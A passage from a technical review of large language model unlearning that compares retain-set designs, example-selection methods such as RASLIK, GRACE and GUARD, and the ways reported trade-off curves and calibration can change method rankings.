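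The 98 forget questions covered 20 little-known people. The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on all the forget, retain and test questions. The retain questions included 364 about direct neighbours and 1,144 about indirect ones, and the researchers added 293 general-knowledge questions to each set. A balanced set used equal numbers of direct and indirect questions for each person. Each cell below gives a forgetting score, then a retention score on 738 mixed test questions. Higher is better for both, and the original model scored 0.30 for forgetting and 0.73 for retention.

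| Retain data and sampling | Gradient difference | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, cyclic | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Indirect, cyclic | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Balanced, cyclic | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
| All, cyclic | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |
| All, matched by person | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.79 |
| One-to-one, fixed | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.37 / 0.71 |
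| One-to-one, redrawn | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 |

With gradient difference, retention depended heavily on the choice of neighbours. Training on direct neighbours alone cut retention to 0.34, and to below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people. Training on indirect neighbours kept it at 0.65. With DPO and NPO, retention stayed close to or above its original level, and the choice of neighbours mostly affected how much the model forgot.

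Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that a retain set should mix different kinds of neighbour, but the amount of data could explain much of the result. The indirect set was more than twice the size of the direct one, counting the general questions. With both gradient difference and NPO, unlearning with the balanced set preserved less than unlearning with the larger indirect set. Using all 1,801 questions did at least as well as using the balanced set on both scores for all three methods.

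### One-to-one, cyclic and matched sampling

The last four rows of the table compare ways of pairing forget and retain examples. One-to-one sampling uses equal numbers of each in every pass, with retain examples that are either the same every time or redrawn at random, as in TOFU's baselines. Cyclic sampling goes through the whole retain set and repeats the forget examples as often as necessary. Matched sampling, which Bushipaka and colleagues call modular entity-level unlearning, pairs questions about Varchi only with retain questions collected for Varchi, and pairs the general questions at random.

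One-to-one sampling removed almost nothing. The researchers call it inefficient, but the failure seems to come from too few updates. Over the four passes of each run, one-to-one sampling used 392 pairs and showed the model each forget question four times, while cyclic sampling used 7,204 pairs and showed each question about 74 times. When the researchers extended one-to-one training with DPO to 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs, it reached 0.79 for forgetting and 0.78 for retention. That is close to matched sampling, with more forgetting than cyclic sampling.

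Matched sampling raised DPO's forgetting score from 0.70 to 0.82 with almost no loss of retention, but made little difference to NPO. With gradient difference, it raised retention by 0.05 but lowered forgetting by 0.08. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that unrelated pairs make the gradients noisier, but they did not measure this.

The results of Bushipaka and colleagues and those of Chang and Lee both cast doubt on the common practice of using a single kind of neighbour, but they differ on which kind is better. With cross-entropy as the retain loss, Chang and Lee found entity neighbours more protective than domain neighbours. Under gradient difference, Bushipaka and colleagues found indirect neighbours more protective than direct ones. The second comparison is confounded by set size, and the two studies define a linked entity differently.

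Bushipaka and colleagues do not test the claim about syntax either. They took their forget questions, direct neighbours and general-knowledge questions from an existing dataset, so the only retain data whose form they could control were the indirect neighbours, which a language model wrote. The forget and retain questions were 40% similar on average, which is Chang and Lee's threshold for calling two questions different.

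### Sixteen tiers of distance

Peleg and colleagues designed SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) to test all these kinds of neighbour together. Its four forget topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 target facts and a retain set in several parts, shown here for the Challenger disaster.

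| Part of the retain set | Examples | Share used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | The shuttle Challenger, apart from the disaster | Half |
| Tiers 1–10 | The Columbia disaster, Chernobyl, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse | Half |
| Tiers 11–15 | The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Apollo 11 | None |
| Syntactic | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m? | Half |
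| Lexical | What is the approximate depth of Challenger Deep in feet? | Half |
| General knowledge | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? | A third |

The remaining questions are for testing, so a model can't score well by memorising the retain answers. Tiers 11 to 15 test whether protection extends to topics absent from training. The tiers are only a rough measure of distance, since Gemini 3 Pro generated them and the researchers corrected them by hand. For example, a bridge collapse is in tier 10 and Apollo 11 is in tier 14, which puts the bridge collapse closer to a shuttle disaster than Apollo 11 is.

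SUITE uses three types of question about each target fact. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the topic. An indirect question, used only in testing, describes the topic without naming it, for example as "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has 15 variants. One language model wrote the training variants, and another wrote the test variants. A fact counts as known if any variant elicits it.

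### Narrow and rich training data

To measure the effect of the training data, Peleg and colleagues also built a narrow version, modelled on an older benchmark, with only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1 to 5. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each version to forget the Challenger disaster, then tested all the models on SUITE. Each cell gives the share of target facts still known, then the average score on the retain questions.

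| Method | Narrow data | SUITE data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% / 51.1% | 100% / 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% / 23.8% | 4% / 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% / 40.8% | 12% / 39.8% |
| Primal-dual | 92% / 39.5% | 36% / 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% / 46.9% | 100% / 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% / 45.7% | 0% / 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% / 47.1% | 0% / 50.5% |

RMU, the method published with WMDP, pushes the network's internal activations on forget data in a random direction. It was the only method that the richer data did not help forget more. Gradient difference gained the most. Its retention rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, most of the way to the original 51.1%, while the share of known facts fell from 16% to 4%. Although it looks like a failed method on the narrow data, it does better than NPO on both measures on SUITE.

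Retain data doesn't account for the whole change, because the forget data changed too. SUITE adds reverse questions to the forget set, which explains much of the improvement in forgetting. A model trained with NPO on the narrow data still revealed 92% of the facts when asked reverse questions. Training on SUITE reduced that to zero but did not improve retention.

The researchers also retuned the methods for SUITE. For gradient difference, they used a tenth of the learning rate used on the narrow data and raised the retain weight λ from 1 to 2. In the tuning runs described earlier, raising λ from 1 to 2 at the new rate added about four points, out of the 21 gained here. Doubling the new rate with λ = 1 lowered retention from 41.4% to 39.7%. No run on SUITE used the old rate, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from changing the learning rate.

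SUITE training also pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format. Without this pairing, gradient difference failed to remove 40% of the facts, compared with 4% when the pairing was used. Retention was 46.2% without the pairing, slightly higher than with it. The pairing therefore improved forgetting but not retention, much as matched sampling did with DPO.

Peleg and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the retain data with JensUn++, their method with bounded losses and rescaled gradients. They kept the forget questions the same and removed one part of the retain set at a time. Retention fell from 50.5% to 48.5% without the syntactic questions, to 49.5% without the lexical ones and to 50.0% without general knowledge. Every version forgot all the target facts. The order agrees with Chang and Lee's view that syntactic neighbours matter most, but the differences are small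 and come from single runs. The score on lexical questions rose from 62% to 68% without lexical training, a difference of about three questions.

### The word "Challenger"

One lexical question asks which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, and after training on the narrow data, only JensUn++ still did. NPO answered C, the primal-dual method answered E, and JensUn answered that the word had no double letter. Gradient difference produced a muddled list of letter positions, and RMU repeated the word "Answer".

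The word "Challenger" appears throughout the narrow forget set, and the narrow retain set doesn't teach the model that the word can be harmless. The effect is clearest with RMU. The RMU model produced gibberish for all ten questions containing the capitalised word, including one about the Dodge Challenger, but gave readable answers when the researchers wrote "challenger" in lower case. It had evidently learned to react to particular tokens. Across all the lexical questions, the score fell from 70% to 42% with gradient difference and to 58% with NPO.

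Dedicated lexical questions may not be needed to prevent this. Removing them from SUITE did little harm, and Peleg and colleagues suggest that tier 0 already included the word in a harmless context.

### Losses in the closest tier

Tier 0 gives the strongest evidence that coverage matters. The original Llama model answered 44% of its questions about the shuttle correctly. After training with JensUn++ on the narrow data, which has no tier 0 questions, the model answered none correctly and even refused to give the year of the shuttle's first flight. When trained on SUITE instead, it answered 36% of the tier 0 test questions correctly. SUITE's added forget questions are unlikely to explain the recovery, since they give the model more to suppress.

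Some of the loss remained even with this coverage. The next table shows a harder test, in which the models unlearned the four topics one after another. Each cell gives the average score on tier 0, then the share of gibberish answers to forget questions. Salem has no tier 0, so the average covers the other three topics.

| Method | Llama, 3B | Ministral, 3B | Qwen, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% / 0.4% | 38.7% / 0.2% | 40.0% / 0.7% |
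| Gradient difference | 17.3% / 84.1% | 12.0% / 94.1% | 18.7% / 30.2% |
| NPO | 24.0% / 25.3% | 25.3% / 12.8% | 9.3% / 30.2% |
| Primal-dual | 30.7% / 79.6% | 18.7% / 58.0% | 13.3% / 91.8% |
| JensUn | 25.3% / 77.2% | 24.0% / 73.2% | 38.7% / 91.9% |
| JensUn++ | 38.7% / 0.0% | 29.3% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |

Gradient difference lost more than half of its tier 0 score on every model, although it had trained on questions from that tier. JensUn++ lost 2.7 to 9.4 points. But when Ministral unlearned all four topics at once, JensUn++ lost 16 points, more than NPO or JensUn did. Peleg and colleagues acknowledge that the closest tier needs further work.

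Knowledge far from the target also needs protection. Gradient difference lowered Llama's scores by about 10 points on tiers 11 to 15, which training did not cover, and by about 5 on tiers 1 to 10. The gap was similar on the other two models. The distant tiers started with higher scores, which explains only part of the gap.

The gibberish rates depend mainly on the forget loss, because all the methods trained on the same data. Gradient difference, NPO and the primal-dual method suppress the right answer without specifying what the model should say instead. JensUn trains the model to give a short refusal, but the model often repeats the start of it. With JensUn++, the model learns a complete sentence. On Llama, the primal-dual method had the best average retention of the five methods, 51.8%, but four fifths of its answers to forget questions were gibberish. A language model judged which answers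 were gibberish, and human raters disagreed with it in 4 of 278 cases.

### Wikipedia text or constructed neighbours

Building a retain set like SUITE's takes far more work than copying text from Wikipedia. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia text with neighbours built from the model's own knowledge. Their method, MAGE, repeatedly asks the model about a target and builds a graph of the names that keep coming up. It then follows paths through the graph that avoid the target and turns the links into questions. When the target is Taylor Swift, the answer to one of these questions is Ed Sheeran.

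The experiments tested both kinds of data on eight RWKU targets with Llama-2-7B, using gradient ascent as the forget loss. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.678 on the targets and 0.690 on neighbouring knowledge.

| Retain loss | Retain data | Targets (lower is better) | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Wikipedia | 0.483 | 0.564 |
| Cross-entropy | Constructed neighbours | 0.486 | 0.584 |
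| KL | Wikipedia | 0.535 | 0.603 |
| KL | Constructed neighbours | 0.541 | 0.616 |

Constructed neighbours protected neighbouring knowledge slightly better than Wikipedia text did with both loss functions, while forgetting was almost the same. The gains amount to about 15% of the neighbouring knowledge the model lost with Wikipedia text. They are far smaller than the gain from SUITE, where the forget data and tuning also changed. Forgetting was weak in all four runs, so there was less damage to prevent than in a run that removes most of the target knowledge.

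Adding more generic text may not help much. *RA²* (2026) reduced a retain set of 500 Wikitext examples to 25, repeating those 25 to keep the amount of training the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25, and it did not decline steadily across the sizes in between. Of two measures of knowledge close to the forget set, one rose from 41.8% to 51.8% and the other fell from 56.3% to 48.4%.

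Among retain examples close to the forget set, variety seems to matter more than similarity. Cong and colleagues varied how many of these examples their EASE method uses. The ten nearest were the most similar to the forget prompts, but a set of 40 gave the best balance of forgetting and retention. The smaller sets covered too few of the answers that the model was supposed to keep.

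## Selecting retain examples, and doing with few or none

To build a neighbour set by hand, a developer has to know what the target is and what lies close to it. Often the developer has only a large, unlabelled corpus and an output that the model should not have produced. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *GRACE* both search such a corpus for forget and retain examples by comparing gradients.

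### Retain examples with opposite gradients

RASLIK, the method of Liu and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy on the undesired output.
2. It computes the same gradient for every example in the corpus and compresses each one to 65,536 numbers, using inner products with random vectors of +1s and −1s. This roughly preserves the cosines between gradients.
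3. It puts the examples with the highest cosines to the undesired output in the forget set and those with the lowest in the retain set.

For one output, compression cut the time to search a corpus of 52,000 examples from 6,480 seconds to 42. Comparing text embeddings took 6 seconds.

RASLIK selects retain examples that make forgetting easier rather than those that most need protection. Suppose the undesired output has the gradient (1, 0), and candidates A, B and C have gradients (−0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). RASLIK picks A first for the retain set. Ordinary training on A makes the undesired output less likely, so it helps the model forget. But a gradient-ascent step of size η on the undesired output changes the losses on A, B and C by −0.8η, 0 and +0.6η, so it harms only C, which RASLIK picks last.

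To isolate the effect of the retain set, Liu and colleagues kept RASLIK's forget set and replaced its retain set with a random one. In one test, the models had to forget a habit of answering with science fiction whenever a prompt began with "Howdy!", and in the other, facts about an invented world. Each cell below gives word overlap with reference answers, first on the material to be forgotten (lower is better), then on ordinary instructions (higher is better).

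| Target | Model | Retain loss | Random retain set | RASLIK retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howdy | OLMo 7B | Cross-entropy | 0.290 / 0.511 | 0.272 / 0.555 |
| Howdy | OLMo 7B | KL | 0.265 / 0.561 | 0.246 / 0.572 |
| Howdy | Pythia 2.8B | Cross-entropy | 0.086 / 0.165 | 0.084 / 0.166 |
| Howdy | Pythia 2.8B | KL | 0.137 / 0.201 | 0.117 / 0.186 |
| Invented world | OLMo 7B | Cross-entropy | 0.199 / 0.299 | 0.176 / 0.272 |
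| Invented world | OLMo 7B | KL | 0.150 / 0.277 | 0.139 / 0.251 |
| Invented world | Pythia 2.8B | Cross-entropy | 0.153 / 0.470 | 0.098 / 0.476 |
| Invented world | Pythia 2.8B | KL | 0.141 / 0.204 | 0.160 / 0.247 |

RASLIK's retain set improved both scores in four of the eight comparisons, one of them by a negligible amount. In the other four, one score improved and the other got worse. Retention improved in only five of the eight, while forgetting improved in seven, as one would expect if training on opposite examples helps the model forget. The tests measure retention on general instructions, so they provide little evidence about neighbouring knowledge.

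### A small set that represents the rest

*GRACE* aims to cover the whole corpus apart from the target. On the retain side, it works as follows:

1. It averages the gradients of 10 or 20 known examples of the target to get a forget direction.
2. It sets aside the examples whose gradients are most similar to that direction, four times as many as the forget set needs, and picks the forget set from this pool.
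3. From every other example's gradient, it removes the component along the forget direction.
4. It sorts the remaining vectors into 10 or 20 clusters.
5. From each cluster, it picks ten examples whose weighted sum comes close to the cluster's average.

Step 5 uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which chooses examples one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones miss. Suppose a cluster contains the vectors (1, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), whose average is about (0.63, 0.4). Picking the two vectors most similar to the average would give the first two, which are nearly identical. Matching pursuit takes one of them, which leaves roughly (0, 0.33) of the average unaccounted for, so it takes (0, 1) next.

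Removing the forget direction leaves candidates A, B and C with gradients of (0, 0.6), (0, 1) and (0, 0.8), so *GRACE* no longer distinguishes the example that forgetting harms from the one it helps. Step 2 also keeps the examples closest to the target out of the retain set, even those the method does not choose for the forget set. This rule could exclude examples such as syntactic neighbours and the closest tier of SUITE.

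The experiments hid 100 Harry Potter examples among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 biosecurity examples among 20,000 medical ones. The table gives utility, averaged over the two tests, when the data is chosen by least similar text embedding, by RASLIK or by GRACE. Utility combines word overlap, answer probability and similarity of meaning on held-out questions. It averaged about 0.68 for Llama and 0.58 for Qwen before unlearning.

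| Unlearning method | Llama 3.1 8B: embedding / RASLIK / GRACE | Qwen 2.5 3B: embedding / RASLIK / GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.21 / 0.30 / 0.46 | 0.18 / 0.11 / 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.39 / 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.49 / 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.33 / 0.45 |
| RMU | 0.26 / 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.31 |

For each unlearning method, the three selection methods had average forgetting scores within 0.012 of each other. GRACE therefore mainly affects retention, and it helps gradient difference most. With SimNPO on Llama, replacing RASLIK's retain set with GRACE's while keeping GRACE's forget set raised utility from 0.51 to 0.57 on the biosecurity test and from 0.42 to 0.48 on Harry Potter. With RASLIK's forget set, the same replacement raised utility from 0.48 to 0.55 on the biosecurity test and from 0.44 to 0.45 on Harry Potter.

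It is harder to tell which part of the method produces the gain. Skipping step 3 with SimNPO raised utility by 0.01 on both tests but reduced forgetting by 0.03 to 0.04. Skipping the clustering made no difference with SimNPO and lowered scores by at most 0.02 with RMU. Changing the number of clusters between 5 and 50 changed utility by up to 0.05, almost as much as the gain from changing the retain set. The experiments also lack a randomly chosen retain set. Both rival methods deliberately choose examples unlike the target, so GRACE may outperform them partly because their rule is poor.

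### Forget examples that count for less

A developer can use the same gradient comparison on the forget side, giving less weight to examples that are costly to forget. For each forget example i, *GUARD* computes

a_i = ḡ_r · g_i,

where g_i is the example's ordinary cross-entropy gradient and ḡ_r is the average gradient over the retain set, both at the original parameters. A positive a_i means that gradient ascent on example i would raise the retain loss. The example's weight in the forget loss is

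w_i = n e^(−a_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(−a_j/τ),

where n is the number of forget examples, so the weights average 1. The temperature τ controls how much they differ. With the paper's value of τ = 0.03, three examples with scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 get weights of 1.44, 1.03 and 0.53.

The next table gives results with Llama-2-7B. Each cell shows the score on forgotten material, then on kept material. The TOFU scores are ROUGE scores on the 10% split, and the MUSE scores are for questions about the news articles.

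| Forget method | TOFU, equal weights | TOFU, GUARD | News, equal weights | News, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.5 / 98.6 | – | 63.9 / 55.2 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.3 / 0.2 | 2.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 8.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.4 / 47.2 | 1.0 / 60.3 | 31.8 / 27.8 | 26.1 / 44.9 |
| NPO | 35.2 / 78.5 | 33.8 / 89.3 | 44.8 / 37.2 | 45.2 / 50.0 |

GUARD raised retention in every comparison and barely weakened forgetting. Plain gradient ascent still fails with GUARD, but the gains with the other two methods are large. GUARD adds little computation because the developer computes the weights only once, before training, so the weights don't adjust when the gradients change.

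*GUARD* proves that the gain in retention from a single small step is proportional to the variance of the scores a_i. If forgetting each example does the same harm, all the weights are 1 and nothing changes. The proof that GUARD also does less harm per unit of forgetting requires another condition, which held in only 40% of trials on the Harry Potter data and 28% on TOFU. Retention still improved on both, so the theory doesn't fully explain the results.

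Reweighting can also leave some of the target in the model, because the examples most entangled with retained knowledge get the lowest weights. The average forgetting score can stay low even if the model retains a few of these examples.

To test how much retain data the scores need, the researchers computed them from a random 20% of the retain set, then from question-and-answer pairs invented by GPT-4. With NPO on TOFU, the score on kept authors was 89.3 with the full set, 87.2 with the sample, 86.1 with the invented pairs and 78.5 without GUARD. Unlearning itself still used the original data in both cases, so the test shows that a small or synthetic sample is enough to set the weights, but not that a model can unlearn safely with so little retain data.

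### Retain conflict token by token

Forget examples mix tokens that reveal the target, such as "Historical Fiction" in the answer about Carmen Montenegro, with ordinary ones, such as "in the genre of". Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, separate the two kinds of token by how much forgetting each one must cost. For a set A of forget tokens, they define the retain conflict as

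κ(A) = min_θ [ R(θ) − R* + Σ_{i∈A} (ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_min) ],

where R is the total retain loss and R* its lowest possible value, ℓ_i is the forget loss on token i, and ℓ_min is the lowest value that loss can take. Retain conflict is the smallest combined shortfall on the two goals that any setting of the parameters can achieve. If some model can fully suppress "Historical Fiction" after Montenegro's name while its retain loss is only 0.1 above the minimum, the conflict for those tokens is at most 0.1. If suppressing "of" after "genre" would raise the retain loss by 3, and leaving it alone would leave the forget loss 2 above its minimum, the conflict is 2, assuming that no compromise does better.

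Gradient conflict describes a small step from the current parameters, whereas retain conflict concerns the best model that training could reach. Computing it exactly would take a separate training run for every token. The method, ATWU, therefore learns the token weights during unlearning:

1. A scorer computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each forget token from the model's internal activations. All the weights start at 0.5.
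2. The model trains on the retain loss plus the weighted forget loss, with the weights fixed.
3. The scorer trains to lower the weighted forget loss, with the model fixed. Penalties keep the average weight near a chosen budget and push each weight towards 0 or 1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate.

The retain loss does not depend on the scorer, so it affects the scorer's token weights only by changing the model. Retain training keeps restoring the probability of tokens such as "of", which leaves their forget loss high, so the scorer shifts its limited budget to tokens that stay suppressed. Yüce and colleagues prove that minimising the combined objective identifies the right tokens to forget if they differ clearly enough from the rest in retain conflict and the budget is correct. The forget loss must also have a lower bound, which rules out plain gradient ascent. They instead use p^β log p, where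 p is the token's probability. This loss reaches its minimum at p = e^(−1/β), so β controls how far the model suppresses a token.

On labelled tokens from TOFU, the learned scores ranked a token that reveals the target above an ordinary one 75% of the time, compared with about 68% for the best earlier scoring rules and an expected 50% for random scores. The researchers then combined different weights and losses on the 10% split with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, forgetting is the percentage fall in a language model judge's score for the target, using the most revealing of several phrasings. Retention lost is the percentage fall for the kept authors.

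| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgetting | Retention lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| True labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| True labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| Learned | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 |
| Learned | Bounded | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| Learned | Bounded, adjusted for uncertain weights | 84.4 | 6.3 |

Even perfect token labels barely improve gradient ascent, which performs about as well with them as the bounded loss does without them. Combining the labels with the bounded loss works far better than using either alone. The full method also did well on larger models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same split, it scored 95.2 on forgetting and lost 3.5 on retention, compared with 39.7 and 17.3 for gradient difference. On RWKU, the method still lost 22.7% of its score on retained knowledge. These results come from single runs, and the gains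 were weaker with very small forget sets, which give the scorer little to learn from.

### How many examples, and how close

RASLIK prefers retain examples far from the target, but Cong and colleagues choose the nearest ones for EASE. They embed every question as a vector and score each retain question by its highest cosine with any forget question:

s_j = max_i cos(retain question j, forget question i).

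The examples with the highest scores form the near-retain set. Cong and colleagues found that these worked better than examples central to the retain set. They also found that EASE, using a ninth as many examples, could match or beat methods that used the full TOFU retain set.

These results support choosing close examples, but only for EASE, which uses them in an unusual way. Its near-retain examples train its assistant models and do not enter a retain loss on the original model, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient difference would benefit as much from the same selection. The rankings of RASLIK and EASE may also differ because of their tests, since general instructions are a poor test of whether a model has kept facts about a forgotten author's closest neighbours.

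The evidence on how many retain examples are needed comes from *RA²*, which cut its retain set from 500 Wikitext examples to 25 and found that MMLU accuracy barely changed. Unlike RMU, RA² moves the model's activations on forget data towards its activations on retain data. It stores 5,000 retain activations as reference points and pulls each forget token's activation towards the three nearest ones. A separate retain loss keeps a higher layer's activations on retain data close to the original model's.

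A few passages may be enough partly because RA² works with individual tokens, and even a short passage supplies many of them. RA² still needed retain data, since MMLU accuracy fell from 56.6% to 26.8% when the researchers removed the retain loss. The experiment doesn't show that 25 question-and-answer pairs would be enough for a cross-entropy retain loss, or that any 25 passages would do.

MMLU is also a weak test of how much variety the retain data need. When the researchers cut the number of reference points from 5,000 to 512, MMLU accuracy stayed at 56.6%, but accuracy on MMLU questions that followed an unrelated WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 37.7%.

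### Subtracting a helper model

Ji and colleagues proposed a different way to reduce the dependence on retain data in 2024. Their method, ULD (unlearning from logit difference), trains a small helper model with the two goals reversed. The helper learns the forget set with ordinary cross-entropy and learns to give uniform predictions on the retain set. When the system answers a question, it subtracts a multiple α of the helper's logits from the original model's:

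z = z_original − α z_helper.

Suppose the original model gives three genres logits of (4, 1, 1) when asked about Montenegro, so "historical fiction" has a probability of 0.91. If the helper gives (3, 0, 0) and α = 1, subtracting the helper's logits leaves (1, 1, 1), and each genre has a probability of one third. On a question about another author, a helper that gives (0, 0, 0) leaves the original prediction unchanged.

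Reversing the goals avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent, because both of the helper's losses have a minimum. The helper also only has to give uniform predictions outside the forget set, which is easier to learn from a limited sample than preserving what the original model knows. Ji and colleagues reported that ULD lost no utility on TOFU, while other methods lost 17% on average for comparable forget quality. Training took less than a third as long.

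ULD still needs some retain data to train the helper to favor no answer on material that should be kept, and it can fail on questions unlike that data. If the helper outputs (1, 0, 0) for another historical novelist, the probability of the right genre falls from 0.91 to 0.79. Cong and colleagues added their second assistant to restore such nearby knowledge. On questions that mixed a forgotten author with a kept one, EASE revealed 22.2% less of the forgotten material than ULD.

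The system has to run the helper for every token it generates. Like EASE, ULD leaves the sensitive information in the original model's parameters, an objection that *GUARD* raises.

### Unlearning without a retain set

FLAT, which Yaxuan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains only on forget data. It teaches the model to favour a template reply, such as a refusal, over the original answer. *GUARD* reports that on the 10% split of TOFU, FLAT scored 76.4 on kept authors and 38.5 on forgotten ones, slightly worse on both than NPO (78.5 and 35.2). On the MUSE news articles, FLAT forgot about as much as NPO and RMU but scored 33.0 on kept text, against 37.2 for NPO and 43.1 for RMU. Using a specified reply evidently prevents the collapse that gradient ascent causes without retain data, but FLAT still preserved less than most methods that had such data.

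A developer who unlearns without retain data still needs test examples of what the model should keep. Even a method that uses retain data can do damage that its main test doesn't detect. With gradient difference on the biosecurity data, the retain set that *GRACE* selected gave Llama a utility of 0.49, compared with 0.18 and 0.34 for the other two selection methods. Yet the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 52.7% to 23.7%, no better than guessing. With SimNPO, GRACE again had the highest utility, at 0.57, but MMLU accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 47.8% for the retain set chosen by least similar embedding.

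MMLU can miss damage too. *RA²* reports that RMU lowered the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model's MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.5%. But when a WMDP question came first, accuracy on the harmless MMLU question that followed fell from 55.9% to 29.5%. The RA² method kept it at 42.2%, with almost the same ordinary MMLU score as RMU. A biology student who mentions a pathogen before asking a harmless question could therefore get a much worse answer from either model.

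## What the reported trade-off curves show and hide

Changing an unlearning method's retain weight, learning rate or stopping time can turn mild forgetting with little damage into thorough forgetting with a lot of damage. A single pair of forgetting and retention scores therefore reflects the developer's choice of settings as well as the method, and researchers increasingly report a trade-off curve that covers a range of settings.

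### How researchers draw a curve

1. They choose a setting to vary, such as λ.
2. They unlearn from the original model once for each value. If they vary the stopping time, they can save several models from one run.
3. They plot each model's score on the target against its score on the knowledge to keep.
4. They drop every model that another one dominates and join the remaining points.

The line estimates the method's Pareto front from only the models the researchers trained. Trying more settings can only improve the line, so a method with thirty runs has an advantage over one with three. A sweep of three fixed weights, like the one Bu and colleagues compared with NGDiff, gives a very rough line. Noise also makes the line look better than it should, because the last step keeps lucky runs and drops unlucky ones. Averaging over several random seeds before that step reduces the problem.

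### Single points can reverse a ranking

Suppose methods A and B both start from a model that scores 90 on the target and 90 on the knowledge to keep. Each cell in this invented table gives the target score, then the retention score.

| Strength of unlearning | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 / 88 | 50 / 88 |
| Medium | 35 / 80 | 20 / 80 |
| Strong | 10 / 60 | 5 / 60 |

B forgets more than A at every level of retention. But suppose A's developer tunes for forgetting and reports a target score of 10 and a retention score of 60, while B's developer tunes for retention and reports 50 and 88. A then ranks higher on retention minus target score, 50 to 38. If B's developer had reported the medium run instead, B would have ranked higher, 60 to 50.

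*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the learning rate reversed the ranking of two unlearning methods. The researchers compared RMU with gradient ascent plus a KL retain term on LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text, using the same ranking score on held-out questions. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU did clearly better and the KL method seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, the KL method did better by a wide margin. When the researchers tuned each of nine methods separately, gradient difference ranked first on LLaVA and second on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

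Their ranking score also has a weakness, because gains on one kind of retain question can cancel losses on another. When gradient difference was applied to LLaVA, accuracy on classification questions about retain images fell from 72.3% to 48.5%, but the score for free-form answers about such images rose from 13.3 to 34.2, presumably because the model had trained on similar retain questions. Averaged over all six retain tests, the unlearned model's "retention" was higher than the original model's.

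### Calibration to equal retention

The obvious remedy is to compare methods at the same level of retention. Tuning each method until it reaches that level is expensive, and small changes in settings can overshoot it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, instead adjust the model after unlearning by blending its parameters θ with the original ones:

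(1 − α)θ0 + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

If a parameter was 0.8 before unlearning and 0.2 after, α = 0.25 sets it to 0.65. The researchers look for the largest α that keeps extraction strength on the data to keep above a set fraction of its original value. They then compare the methods by extraction strength on the forget set alone. Each value of α requires a new evaluation but no new training. The comparison of GRU with its baselines at equal utility, described earlier, used the same kind of blending.

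Blending works as a control only if the scores change smoothly with α. Wang and colleagues found mostly smooth changes for four methods and two models on the 5% split of TOFU. But blending can only undo unlearning. If the required retention in the invented example is 80, blending can pull A's strong run back to about 35 / 80 but leaves B's mild run at 50 / 88, so A would still appear to forget more. Calibration gives a fair comparison only if every method's retention has first fallen below the required level.

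The next table shows calibrated results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Each cell gives extraction strength on the forget set (lower is better), first for the original wording and then for paraphrases.

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.70 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.24 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.12 |
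| Gradient ascent with KL | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.28 / 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.11 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.75 / 0.32 |

The older methods look much better here than in most comparisons. With the original wording, gradient ascent with a KL term beats NPO on all three splits. This is partly because the researchers tuned λ, settling on 2 for gradient difference, 10 for the KL term and 20 for NPO, whereas many papers leave it at 1.

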